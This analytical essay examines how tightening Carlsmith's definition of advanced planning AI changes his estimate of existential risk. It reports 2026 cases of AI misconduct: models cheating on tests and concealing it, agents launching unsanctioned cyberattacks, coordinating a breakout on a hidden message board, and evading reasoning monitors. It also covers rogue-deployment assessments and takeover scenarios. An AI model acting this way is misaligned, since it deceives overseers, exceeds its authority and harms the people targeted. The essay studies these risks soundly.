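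A system trained only to predict text might also learn to plan internally because planning improves its predictions, and its developers might be unable to tell. It might also work out strategically important facts from information that looked irrelevant to its developers.

The effect of a stricter threshold on these reasons depends on which condition becomes stricter. If the capability condition requires machines that can do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, the incentives premise becomes easier to accept, because the definition then includes employers' reason for wanting such machines. A stricter planning condition makes the premise harder to accept. A company that wants a better price from a supplier needs an agent that negotiates the contract and then stops. Carlsmith counts such an agent if it meets his other conditions. If the threshold required goals that the system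 pursues indefinitely, usefulness would be a much weaker reason to expect qualifying systems, because few customers want systems like that.

So far, companies are buying AI that fits the looser kind of planning. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes people setting up agents to do market research, compare insurance plans, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, though the agents still make mistakes. This is good evidence of demand for software that can plan and carry out errands, but weaker evidence of demand for APS systems, since an agent can compare insurance plans without outperforming the best humans at anything that brings power.

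Wide use could also lag far behind feasibility. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the delay between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25 percent chance of less than three years and a 50 percent chance of less than ten. Strong incentives can exist throughout that period, so the delay doesn't make the incentives premise false. It matters more for the later premises, which concern deployed systems.

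### Drexler's services and the problem of counting

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI could take the form of many specialised services. One service might design a circuit, another might check the design, and others might develop new services when customers need them. Together they could do the work people imagine giving to a superintelligent agent, although none would be a general agent with goals of its own. If he is right, the economy could get most of the benefits of advanced AI without APS systems.

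Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. He notes that translating a language or classifying a protein doesn't seem to need planning, and that factories show how much can be gained from specialisation. People worried about the risks of planners have a further reason to prefer services. But he replies that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unbounded goals, and an APS system need not have either trait. Drexler's case is therefore stronger against a strict planning condition than against Carlsmith's loose one. Even if nobody needs an AI with unbounded goals, many firms may need one that can plan a product launch.

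A harder case arises when a company deliberately combines services into a planner, as in Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive. Two people can then agree completely about what software companies will use but disagree about the incentives premise, because one applies the definition to each module and the other applies it to the combined system.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if APS systems are feasible, firms have a 30 percent chance of automating strategic work mainly with single planners, a 60 percent chance of doing it by combining specialised services, and a 10 percent chance of leaving it to people. If she judges each service separately, only the single planners count as APS systems, and she gives the incentives premise about 30 percent. If she judges the combined services as one system, they count too, and she gives it 90 percent. With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged,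 the chain estimate is 1.9 percent in the first case and 5.8 percent in the second.

Her other credences should also change. Modules give people a place to intervene. A manager can take over approving plans, and engineers can inspect what one module passes to the next. If this makes combined services easier to control than single planners, counting them as agentic should lower her later credences. If she leaves them out, she has to find another place in her total risk for any catastrophe they might cause.

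Carlsmith counts a system as planning if treating it as a planner predicts its behaviour, which suggests a way to decide what to count. Suppose a manager reviews every proposal from the automated chief executive and rejects half of them for reasons that no module represents. Predictions of the company's behaviour that assume the software is pursuing earnings will often be wrong. If the manager approves everything without reading it, those predictions will be right, and the software is in effect the planner. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that where the human's part doesn't meaningfully constrain the whole, it may make no difference whether a human or a machine performs it.

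Carlsmith expects pressure towards the second arrangement, because people hold up the work more as the software around them gets faster. Drexler disputes this. On Carlsmith's view, a firm can move from services to a planner by supervising its existing software less. Under a loose threshold, the incentives premise therefore depends partly on how much supervision companies will pay for.

### Whether systems in 2026 already qualify

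Carlsmith's capability condition requires AI systems to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Of the tasks he lists, persuasion may have the clearest evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. On a loose reading, this meets the condition. A sceptic can reply that persuading one person in a conversation falls far short of winning an election, and that only winning the election brings much power.

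The evidence on hacking is harder to compare with Carlsmith's condition. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a simulated attack that reaches its targets through software they rely on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. Nobody had asked for the attack, which is more relevant to alignment than to capability. The results show a rapid gain in skill, but they don't show how the model compares with the best human hackers, which is the comparison Carlsmith's condition requires.

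Machines do not yet meet a strict capability condition, which requires them to do roughly every task better and more cheaply than people. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The paper projects success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend continues. But that projection is for work of "minimally sufficient quality", which is far below the better-than-human standard, and it covers only text-based tasks.

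Mertens and colleagues also found that capabilities mostly improve broadly and gradually, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few areas. If skills rise together in this way, the wait between the loose capability threshold and the strict one is likely to be shorter than if they rose in isolated jumps, and fewer futures will contain only in-between systems in 2070. With isolated jumps, machines could be excellent at hacking for decades while remaining useless at most jobs.

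Carlsmith thought systems such as MuZero already met his loose planning condition in 2021, so the remaining question is whether systems that act in the wider world do too. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Finishing two days' work seems to require something like planning, but Carlsmith warns against inferring that a system plans because its task seems to require it, and gives AlphaStar as one of his examples.

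*My AI Opinions* grants that AI is in a sense already "smart" enough for most knowledge work, but calls it confused, "unagentic" and lacking in situational awareness. This is a serious objection to saying that current systems meet a strict planning condition, which would require them to pursue goals reliably over long periods. It is a weaker objection to saying that they meet the loose condition, because an agent that often gets confused can still plan at other times.

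The most relevant evidence on strategic awareness comes from forecasting. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from the same blog, AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win the next election. Carlsmith's rough test instead uses conditional questions, such as what would happen if the system had more computing power. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for the essay thought the systems were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether they were better than an average smart human.

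Carlsmith requires a system to answer questions "about as well as humans can," so whether current systems meet this requirement depends on which humans he means. They may well match an ordinary well-informed person, but probably not an expert strategist. The system must also use this understanding when it makes plans, and a high forecasting score doesn't show that it does.

The evidence for the three conditions also comes from different systems. The best persuader, the best forecaster and the agent that can work for two days may be three separate products, while an APS system must combine their abilities. This matters less because the timelines premise requires only that an APS system be feasible. Carlsmith allows one system to consist of many smaller ones, and a developer could try to connect existing products. But testing the parts separately can't settle whether the combined system would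 use its knowledge of power in planning.

Researchers disagree even about whether existing systems meet simpler thresholds. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a small poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of those polled, 22.3 percent said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, while 52.4 percent said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll defined AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside the system's training. This definition is broader than Carlsmith's capability condition but sets a lower standard on each task, so neither is stricter than the other.

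There is a good case that the loose threshold has been met by late 2026, though strategic awareness is the most doubtful part. The strict capability threshold has not been met.

### What follows if the loose threshold has been met

The disagreement about current systems has little effect on the timelines premise, because the premise only requires that APS systems become feasible by 2070. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they are already feasible, and another thinks there is a 30 percent chance. Both think that if APS systems aren't feasible yet, there is a 90 percent chance they will be by 2070. The first forecaster should then give the premise a probability of 97 percent, and the second 93 percent.

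With the timelines premise near 100 percent, the chain estimate nearly equals the conditional risk. The remaining uncertainty is about whether people will want these systems, whether they can align them and whether they can contain the failures. If a reader also thinks the incentives clearly exist and keeps Carlsmith's last four credences, the product is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 9.9 percent, almost double his 5.1 percent.

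She shouldn't automatically keep those credences. In 2021 Carlsmith was estimating the danger from APS systems that might first become feasible at any time before 2070 and might be much more capable than his threshold required. If they are feasible in 2026, something could go wrong at any point in the more than four decades that remain, which is a reason to raise the later credences. But there is also reason to lower those credences, because the first systems to qualify have done so narrowly, perhaps through persuasion alone, and people can study them before stronger ones arrive.

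For a forecaster who prefers the strict capability threshold, the timelines premise is still uncertain. If she gives it 65 percent, her conditional risk must be about 1.5 times the conditional risk under the loose threshold for the two chain estimates to agree. If she gives it 30 percent, her conditional risk must be about 3.3 times as high.

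## How the threshold changes the chance of misalignment, power-seeking and loss of control

A stricter threshold can change the conditional risk in three ways. The systems that meet it plan better or know more about power, so they should be more dangerous. People can build them by 2070 mostly in futures where AI progresses quickly, and fast progress may leave too little time to solve alignment. But in any one future, these systems arrive later than those that meet only a looser threshold, and the shorter time left before 2070 lowers the conditional risk, perhaps by enough to outweigh the other two effects.

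### What better planning and awareness add

Carlsmith expects a planning system with problematic objectives to seek power when it is pursuing those objectives in the situation at hand, power would help, and its model of the world is good enough for it to notice this. Strategic awareness matters mainly for the last condition. For example, more computers might help his misaligned electrical-grid system work out how to supply only one town. The system can plan to hack into them if it also models computer networks and the people who guard them, but not if it models only cables and weather.

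Even simple systems can learn the value of resources inside a small world. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulation with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded them only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders, yet they learned to control the blocks and ramps. The hiders, for example, learned to lock a ramp inside their room so that the seekers couldn't use it to get in. Carlsmith, who describes the experiment, isn't sure how much the agents planned, but any planning they did involved no knowledge of the world outside the game. A stricter threshold therefore widens the range of things a system can recognise as useful, from ramps to money, computers and political influence, rather than creating the tendency to seize useful things.

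To deceive people, a system must do more than understand that power is useful. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception by language models, it must also know its own situation, choose actions for their expected consequences and represent what people believe. A threshold that required situational as well as strategic awareness would therefore select the systems best able to behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

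The planning condition matters because of time horizons. Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives give a system weaker reasons to deceive people or gather resources, since these often help only in the long run. An agent that wants a good price from a supplier today gains little from working for a year to win its owner's trust. A threshold that required open-ended goals would exclude that agent and keep the systems that could benefit from long-term deception or resource gathering.

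Greater capability can make an AI system more dangerous even if its objectives stay the same. Carlsmith compares AI systems to a contractor, Bob, who cares only about his own money. Hiring Bob is safe enough because he has no access to the company's bank account and would risk punishment if he stole. If Bob kept the same goal but became much better at hacking and avoiding detection, these safeguards might fail.

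### Faster progress and a shorter window

The dates when systems become possible to build can change the conditional risk even if strict systems are no more dangerous than in-between ones. Suppose progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability. In the fast future, people can build loose systems from 2030 and strict ones from 2040. In the slow future, the dates are 2050 and 2085. A forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 12 percent in the fast future, where alignment research falls behind, and at 4 percent in the slow one. She also thinks strict systems would be involved in any catastrophe in the fast future.

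Both futures have loose systems by 2070, so the conditional risk for the loose threshold is the average of the two futures' risks, 8 percent. Only the fast future has strict systems by then, so the conditional risk for the strict threshold is 12 percent. Tightening the threshold raises the conditional risk by half because it excludes the slow future. The chain estimate still falls from 8 to 6 percent, because the forecaster no longer counts the catastrophes caused in the slow future by systems that meet only the loose threshold.

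This argument is weaker than it looks because strict systems arrive later than loose ones in every future, which gives researchers more years to prepare and in-between systems to practise on. In the example, loose systems arrive in 2040 on average, and strict systems also arrive in 2040 in the only future that has them by 2070. If the danger depends on how many years researchers have to prepare, tightening the threshold doesn't change the risk in this example. It raises the risk only if fast progress is itself dangerous, for example because each generation of systems replaces the last before anyone has studied the older one properly.

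Fast progress may even help in one respect. Carlsmith notes that timelines can affect how much evidence current systems provide about future risks. If systems that meet the strict definition arrive soon, they will probably resemble current ones, so more of what researchers learn now will apply to them.

The effect of a late arrival is easier to calculate. Suppose strict systems have a 0.4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each year after they become feasible. The risk by 2070 is about 13 percent if they become feasible in 2035, and about 4 percent if they become feasible in 2060. With a deadline of 2100, the figures would be 23 and 15 percent. Much of the reduction therefore comes from Carlsmith's choice of deadline, and it offers little reassurance about the risk over the whole century.

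### How each premise responds

These effects don't fall equally on the alignment, high-impact failures and disempowerment premises, even leaving aside the differences in their logical form.

Alignment probably gets harder as systems become more capable, because people find it harder to tell what a system is pursuing. Carlsmith describes an AI system whose designers wanted it to finish a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the way. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. Anyone watching can see that mistake, but the same kind of mistake might look like success if a system were running a company's finances with strategies that nobody on the staff could follow.

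Tests may also become less informative. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too quickly, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to "play dead" in the test environment and then reproduced quickly outside it. They had no strategic awareness, but a system that has it could work out for itself which behaviour its testers want to see. This would make it easier to build a misaligned system that looks attractive.

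Fast progress makes alignment much harder because it limits how much research people can do before agentic AI arrives. An arrival close to the deadline, such as in 2065, does little by itself to make the problem easier.

A stricter definition could raise or lower the probability of the high-impact failures premise. More capable systems can do more damage when they fail, and companies find them harder to resist because they are more useful. But Carlsmith expects systems that predict consequences well to make fewer of the mistakes that get them caught. He also points out that people respond to danger. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to keep dying in crashes. Companies might be similarly cautious with a machine that could do nearly every human job, while thousands of less careful users ran weaker systems. If systems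 that meet the stricter definition arrive later, there are also fewer years in which to deploy them and make mistakes with them.

Disempowerment depends most directly on capability. In an example Carlsmith takes from Ben Garfinkel, a police robot pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys human instructions. This is misaligned power-seeking, but it doesn't lead to disempowerment. A system can also fail to gain power because it relies on a skill it lacks, like a brilliant hacker who seeks influence by writing bad journalism. A machine that can do nearly every job has fewer such weaknesses, so its attempts to gain power are more likely to spread. Carlsmith compares misaligned systems of this kind to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads.

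Suppose the stricter threshold lowers the timelines premise from 65 to 40 percent. The overall risk then stays the same only if the conditional risk rises from 7.9 to 12.8 percent. If the other credences don't change, a forecaster could reach that figure with revisions that each look modest, raising alignment difficulty from 40 to 47 percent, high-impact failures from 65 to 76 and disempowerment from 40 to 47. If she thinks only disempowerment becomes more likely, she must raise it from 40 to 65 percent, which requires much more confidence about what systems that meet the stricter threshold could do.

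### Reasons the risk might not rise

The philosopher David Wallace, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, suspects that people will be able to build such systems only if they understand the systems' goals. If he is right, a stricter threshold could make alignment difficulty less likely, because people who had built systems that met it would also have learned a lot about controlling objectives.

Current methods are evidence against this. Developers choose a network's design, its training process and a standard for good performance, then use training to find a system that meets it. Carlsmith says the ability to create such systems often far exceeds the understanding of how they work. He imagines training a system on mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows, and nobody will notice until someone moves the arrow. Wallace could reply that methods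 like these will never produce a machine that does nearly every job. No machine has met that threshold yet, so the success of current methods doesn't refute him.

An anonymous reviewer makes the related suggestion that greater capability may itself need better control, because customers don't want a powerful system they can't rely on to do what they ask. Carlsmith largely accepts this. If developers can't give cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects them to have trouble selling the robots, not to sell thousands that kill people's cats. But the market rewards good behaviour that customers and testers can see, so a system can be reliable enough to sell and still seek power in a situation nobody tested.

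David Thorstad, another philosopher who reviewed the report, and J. Dmitri Gallow both question the inference from agency to power-seeking. Gallow used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found some bias towards choices that leave more options open later, but he thinks such biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe. If the bias is weak, better planning may help an agent pursue a modest goal without making it much more likely to seek power.

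The best reply is that even a weak preference for power may be enough if capable systems can get it with little effort. Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This supports a higher conditional risk under a stricter capability threshold, but it doesn't show how much higher.

Training could also teach a system never to consider seizing power. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and Garfinkel compares it to how rarely people consider murder. But murder seldom helps people get what they want, so they lose little by ignoring it. A system with problematic objectives would have to keep overlooking plans that would work, while understanding the world well enough to find them. Carlsmith calls this "a delicate dance". A system that meets a stricter threshold understands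 the world better, which makes those plans harder to overlook.

Another doubt is whether very capable systems would pursue bad goals consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides AI models' errors into bias and variance. An error is bias if the model gives the same wrong answer every time it attempts a task, and variance if its answers change unpredictably between attempts. A model whose errors are mostly variance is more likely to act erratically than to pursue a bad goal consistently.

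Larger models became more erratic in some experiments and less erratic in others. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove erratic errors, and they expect AI systems to cause some industrial accidents but to be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This is a good reason not to raise the conditional risk automatically. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because Carlsmith's premises don't cover a terrible accident that involves no power-seeking.

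### Misconduct in weaker and stronger models

Recent tests show no consistent relationship between a model's capability and its misconduct. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, compares models under neutral conditions and under conditions that induce deception. More capable models generally had lower rates of induced deception in tool-use tasks, but slightly higher rates in coding. In long tasks, the rates were often close to 100 percent for weak and strong models alike, so capability could make little visible difference.

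At similar levels of coding ability, Anthropic's Claude models deceived more often when induced to than OpenAI's GPT models did. Two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, had similar deception rates despite different capability scores. How a company trains its models may therefore affect deception more than modest differences in capability do, and a capability threshold does not account for training.

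The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no steady rise either. It gave models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and counted how often they cheated. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), a model cheats in AISI's sense if it pursues its goal by doing something the rules clearly forbid or by going beyond the limits of the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for three successive OpenAI models as 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 percent of runs and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent.

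The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 67 cheating runs out of 475, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. If AISI ran the other OpenAI models about as often, chance could explain the differences between the three. The results therefore make a large increase in cheating across these models unlikely, at least on these tasks, but they don't show that newer models cheat less.

METR got a more worrying result with software tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked ordinary in AISI's comparison, had the highest cheating rate that METR had recorded for any publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

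The cheating also made it hard to measure how capable the model was. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete half the time ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Behaviour that makes a system worrying can therefore also make it unclear whether the system meets a threshold.

Models may be more likely to cheat on longer tasks. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's earlier findings, reports cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Measuring how much cheating increases with length would require a matching figure for short tasks, but these runs show that a model can appear to pass a difficult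 test of planning without doing the work.

It is also unclear how much of this comes from bad objectives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) surveys cases in which models get a good score without doing the intended task. It quotes Kunvar Thaman's finding that the model gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of such episodes, which suggests that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Clearer instructions may help if a model misunderstands the rules, but a model that understands them and breaks them anyway is closer to what Carlsmith has in mind.

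### How often, and how much harm

GPT-6 Astra shows why the frequency of misconduct is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misconduct and Sol received 73. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

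AISI's September 2026 comparison points the other way. Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally attacked targets outside them.

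| Measure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating in AISI's cyber tasks | 14.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% | not given | The Decoder |
| Runs with a completed, unsanctioned attack in AISI's simulation | not given | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% | Help Net Security |
| More serious flags in the 54,218-task simulation | not given | not given | 73 | 34 | Socket |

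These results can all be accurate, because a model may break rules less often in ordinary work but go further when a difficult task gives it an opportunity. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is in one sense better behaviour than never asking, and it suggests that a person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

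The rise from 0 to 29.2 percent reflects skill as well as willingness, since a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test from December 2026 in which breaking in was the assigned task, so success showed skill, not misconduct. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time.

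This test also had important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, the difference between the models was as large as it could be.

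Carlsmith's premises depend roughly on how often systems misbehave multiplied by how much harm they can do when they misbehave. Suppose Astra and Sol faced the same tasks, so that Astra really was flagged less than half as often. Astra's expected harm would still be higher if its average violation could do more than about 2.1 times as much harm as Sol's. As models improve, a forecaster could therefore reasonably keep or even lower her credence in alignment difficulty while raising her credence in disempowerment.

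### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, is the clearest real case of agents seeking access that nobody meant them to have. OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated hack lasting several days, which the agents organised on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board. The agents found a general way to cheat the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make its scoring system accept the cheating.

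This looks a lot like instrumental convergence. None of the agents needed to want control over anything beyond the test. They were trying to get a good score, and communication, concealment and access to other people's computers helped them do that. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by another of the investigators, suggested much the same explanation. This explanation weakens the objection that agents must have grand or unusual goals before they seek power.

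Not every agent in that position will necessarily do so. An extract quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes one agent that recognised another was acting maliciously and refused to take part. Thorstad and Gallow could fairly cite this as evidence that agency alone doesn't determine what a system does. The investigators spent only six days in total at OpenAI, and one commenter criticised the company for the restrictive terms of their access.

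The incident shows that some systems in 2026 could coordinate an attack, but not how much more likely they were to do so than their weaker predecessors.

Agents also took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given this setup. Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved models from another company.

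He has a point that the incident may not reflect ordinary use, where companies normally leave the filters on. But Carlsmith's standard of practical PS-alignment covers whatever inputs people in fact supply, including those from a careless setup, and in this case agents given such inputs went beyond their authority.

### From tests to catastrophe

None of these tests measures the probability of catastrophe. The high-impact failures premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and disempowerment would require AI systems to keep their power while governments, companies and other AI systems tried to take it back. A simulation that ends when an attack succeeds leaves out nearly all of this. The tests also put models in situations that researchers chose because something might go wrong. A 29.2 percent rate of completed attacks in such a situation is little evidence of how often the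 situation will occur in ordinary use.

The models may also behave differently because they know they are in a test, which AISI names as the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that spots a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it expects somebody to check. OpenAI (2026) uses models' written reasoning to measure "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about how people are grading or monitoring it. But OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade its monitoring of written reasoning in adversarial tests, where it mostly instructed them to. Greater awareness of being tested could therefore reduce the misbehaviour on record without making the system safer.

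Every model in these comparisons falls below the strict capability threshold. The comparisons may show a trend among in-between systems, but a forecaster who applies them to systems that meet the strict threshold has to assume that the trend continues, and the cheating rates don't show a clear trend.

The closest thing to evidence about loss of control is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. METR expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially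 in the following months.

METR's assessment supports assigning a higher probability to the disempowerment premise for more capable systems, because METR's concern was limited mostly by what the agents could not yet do. It gives much less reason to raise the probability of the alignment premise, since METR thought a motive was already plausible in systems well below the strict threshold. How much to raise the disempowerment probability is still a matter of judgement. Permanent control over nearly all of humanity goes far beyond a small group of unauthorised agents inside one company, and METR's assessment doesn't estimate the chance that one would lead to the other.

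## Catastrophes caused by systems below the strict threshold

Tightening the threshold lowers the chain estimate by the probability that in-between systems cause a catastrophe on their own. If these systems account for a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 5.1 percent, the estimate falls to 5.0 percent, and if they account for half, it falls to 2.6 percent.

The in-between systems' share of the danger also determines whether the conditional risk rises or falls. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold lowers the timelines premise from 65 to 40 percent, a cut of about 38 percent. The conditional risk therefore rises if in-between systems account for less than about 38 percent of the danger, and falls if they account for more. If they account for half, it falls from 7.9 to about 6.4 percent. Anyone who expects a stricter definition to raise the conditional risk is assuming that the systems it excludes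 account for a small enough share of the danger.

Nobody can measure this share, because no AI system has yet disempowered humanity. Estimates differ, largely because people disagree about how sharply the danger grows as AI systems become more capable.

### A narrow band of capability

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2021) thinks the most capable systems are the ones to worry about. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he contrasts an AI that can make a lot of money on the stock market with one that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. He suspects that few systems will land in the narrow range of capability between the two, where they "do a trillion dollars worth of damage, but don't Kill All Humans."

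Soares's reason is that a small improvement in thinking can greatly increase what a system achieves. An AI that gets 90 percent of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't get 90 percent of the machine's effect. He expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. If AI systems cross a gap like that quickly, developers might pass through the whole band in a weekend.

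Carlsmith replied that technologies often improve steadily after a poor start. Powered planes flew only hundreds of feet in 1903, and it took time before they could cross the Atlantic. A system that could almost build nanotechnology might likewise be able to do quite a lot. But he found the comparison with six-year-olds more convincing. He said he was thinking about revising his credence in the disempowerment premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had allowed. Their numbers differ most on this premise, which Carlsmith gives 40 percent and Soares, in a quick estimate, gives 95.

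If Soares is right, tightening the threshold excludes little of the risk, provided that the strict threshold is below the point where systems become lethal. Carlsmith's preferred strict standard may be above that point. An AI that could design lethal nanomachines but was useless at most human jobs would have passed through Soares's band without meeting a standard that requires machines to do nearly every job. If such systems arrived ten years before systems that met the strict standard, they could pose most of the danger even though the band was narrow.

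Soares probably wouldn't expect a ten-year wait. He thinks that really good AI programmers and theorem provers would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI", so strict systems should follow soon. On his view, a stricter definition leaves out little of the risk only if danger rises sharply with capability and the important abilities arrive at about the same time. Mertens and colleagues found that AI improves broadly and gradually on text-based work tasks. The breadth gives some support to the second condition, and the gradual pace gives some reason to doubt the first, though office work may be a poor guide to nanotechnology.

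How much danger a stricter definition excludes also depends on which condition is tightened. Soares expects that the AI systems likely to kill people will have strategic awareness, and Carlsmith thinks his argument needs it, so both should expect a stricter awareness condition to exclude little danger. A stricter planning condition could exclude more. Soares would say that any AI able to design a machine that does something specific in the real world is planning, even if it only prints schematics for people to build. If the threshold required open-ended goals, such an AI might not qualify, and the definition would then exclude some of the systems he fears most.

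### Many weaker systems together

A system that could never take over the world alone may still be dangerous if there are enough others like it. Carlsmith points out that the risks from many decisions to deploy systems accumulate, even though each decision may add very little. The misaligned behaviour of many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused.

Suppose people deploy 50 strict systems, each with a 0.1 percent chance of starting a catastrophe, and 5,000 in-between systems, each with a 0.001 percent chance. Each strict system is a hundred times as dangerous, but there are a hundred times as many in-between systems, so each group has about a 4.9 percent chance of starting at least one catastrophe. How much of the danger comes from each group therefore depends on how many systems of each kind people use as well as how dangerous each one is.

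This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, but they may not. If developers train all 5,000 in-between systems in the same flawed way, the systems may all behave well or all fail together. That makes it less likely that at least one fails, but a failure would be much harder to contain.

In the second half of *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes how such a failure might happen. Developers select AI systems that do well in training. A system that seeks influence will do well, because good performance is a way to gain it. Once in use, these systems provide useful services and give reasonable advice. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some automated systems to malfunction, which worsens the emergency and causes others to malfunction. At some point, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from controlling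 what comes afterwards than from continuing to cooperate, and people can no longer recover control.

Christiano's scenario is misaligned power-seeking, so it belongs in total risk. It is less clear that in-between systems could bring it about. An automated police force and an automated company each do one kind of work, so neither has to meet the strict capability threshold. But Christiano also supposes that influence-seeking systems can outthink the people trying to detect them, who may be using AI as well. That requires at least great skill at deception.

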